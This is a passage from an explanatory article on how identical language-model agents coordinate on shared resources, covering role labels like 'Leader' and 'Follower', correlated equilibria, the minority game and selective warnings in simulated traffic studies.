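*Theory of Scene* reports tests in which the models ran without sampling randomness. Agents using the method succeeded in 0.7% of attempts when their descriptions were identical, 92.7% when they were labeled "A0" and "A1", and 100% when they were labeled "Leader" and "Follower". Labels did not help agents that did not use the method. In one of the three settings, agents labeled Leader and Follower that only reasoned about their next action never succeeded, because both drew the same conclusion and collided again after every failure.

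Asking agents to predict each other worked less well than the method. At the usual level of randomness, these agents succeeded 73% of the time when they had to split up, compared with 99% for the method. Their predictions were right about 30% of the time in these tasks, but over 90% of the time when both agents had to choose the same target.

The two agents share a goal, so this is weaker evidence about competitors. *Theory of Scene* also includes a game in which five agents each harvest for themselves from a common stock that regrows. With the method, the stock lasted for 85% of the 12 rounds on average, compared with 32% for agents that predicted one another. But that game mostly rewards agents for taking equally modest shares, so it doesn't test whether self-interested agents would accept unequal roles.

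### Signals that assign different actions

A traffic light is a shared signal that prevents collisions by showing green to one road and red to the other. The broadcast about the emptier road effectively gives all 50 drivers the same advice. Game theorists call a set of signals a correlated equilibrium if no one gains by ignoring their signal while the others follow theirs.

The split of seven agents at server A and two at server B is stable because no agent can improve its chance of success by switching. An agent at A succeeds with probability 6/7, which would fall to 2/3 if it moved to B. An agent at B is certain to succeed, but would have only a 3/4 chance if it moved to A. Self-interested agents would therefore follow a signal that assigned these places, although all of them would prefer one of the two places at B.

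A public signal can also lead to different actions if the agents themselves differ. Suppose 50 cars have number plates from 1 to 50. Odd plates take the first road on odd dates and the second on even dates, and even plates do the reverse. Every driver sees the same date, but 25 use each road. Nobody gains by switching, because the other road would then carry 26 cars and take 61.6 minutes instead of 60. If the 50 cars are a random selection from a large city, the number of odd plates varies from day to day, and the rule splits the cars no more evenly than coin tosses would. Labels do better than coin tosses only if they are balanced among the agents who are present.

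The minority game also relies on both a shared signal and private differences. Cavagna's agents could coordinate even with a random history, as long as they all saw it, because each had its own strategies and so could respond differently to the same signal. A shared signal tends to hinder coordination among copies of a language model, because they interpret it in the same way and so act alike.

A message that recommends the same action to all agents can still help if there is enough capacity for everyone who follows it. Sharing the news that server A had recovered raised Sol's average from 2.12 completed jobs to 6.00, because most of its agents ignored A without the message. When A could process only three jobs, the same news lowered Luna's average from 4.71 to 3.75. When six jobs were left instead of nine, sending them all to A wasted nothing.

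Someone who controls a message can create differences between agents by sending it to only some of them. In groups of 20 GPT-5.4 mini drivers, Ezaki and colleagues gave some the warning and the rest yesterday's travel times. The average trip was 71 minutes with nobody warned, 65 with five warned, 69 with ten and 95 with all 20. About 70% of drivers who saw the times took the emptier road, while hardly any warned drivers did, so warning roughly 30% of the group splits it about evenly between the roads on average. Even the best of these groups was slower than drivers who chose by coin toss, who averaged 62 minutes.

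Someone who chooses which agents receive a warning has some central influence, but less than someone who assigns each driver a road. Numeric labels require even less intervention during play, because agents can apply a common rule to numbers they already have. Someone must still ensure that all agents interpret the numbers the same way, and that agents with certain labels do not always get the worse role.
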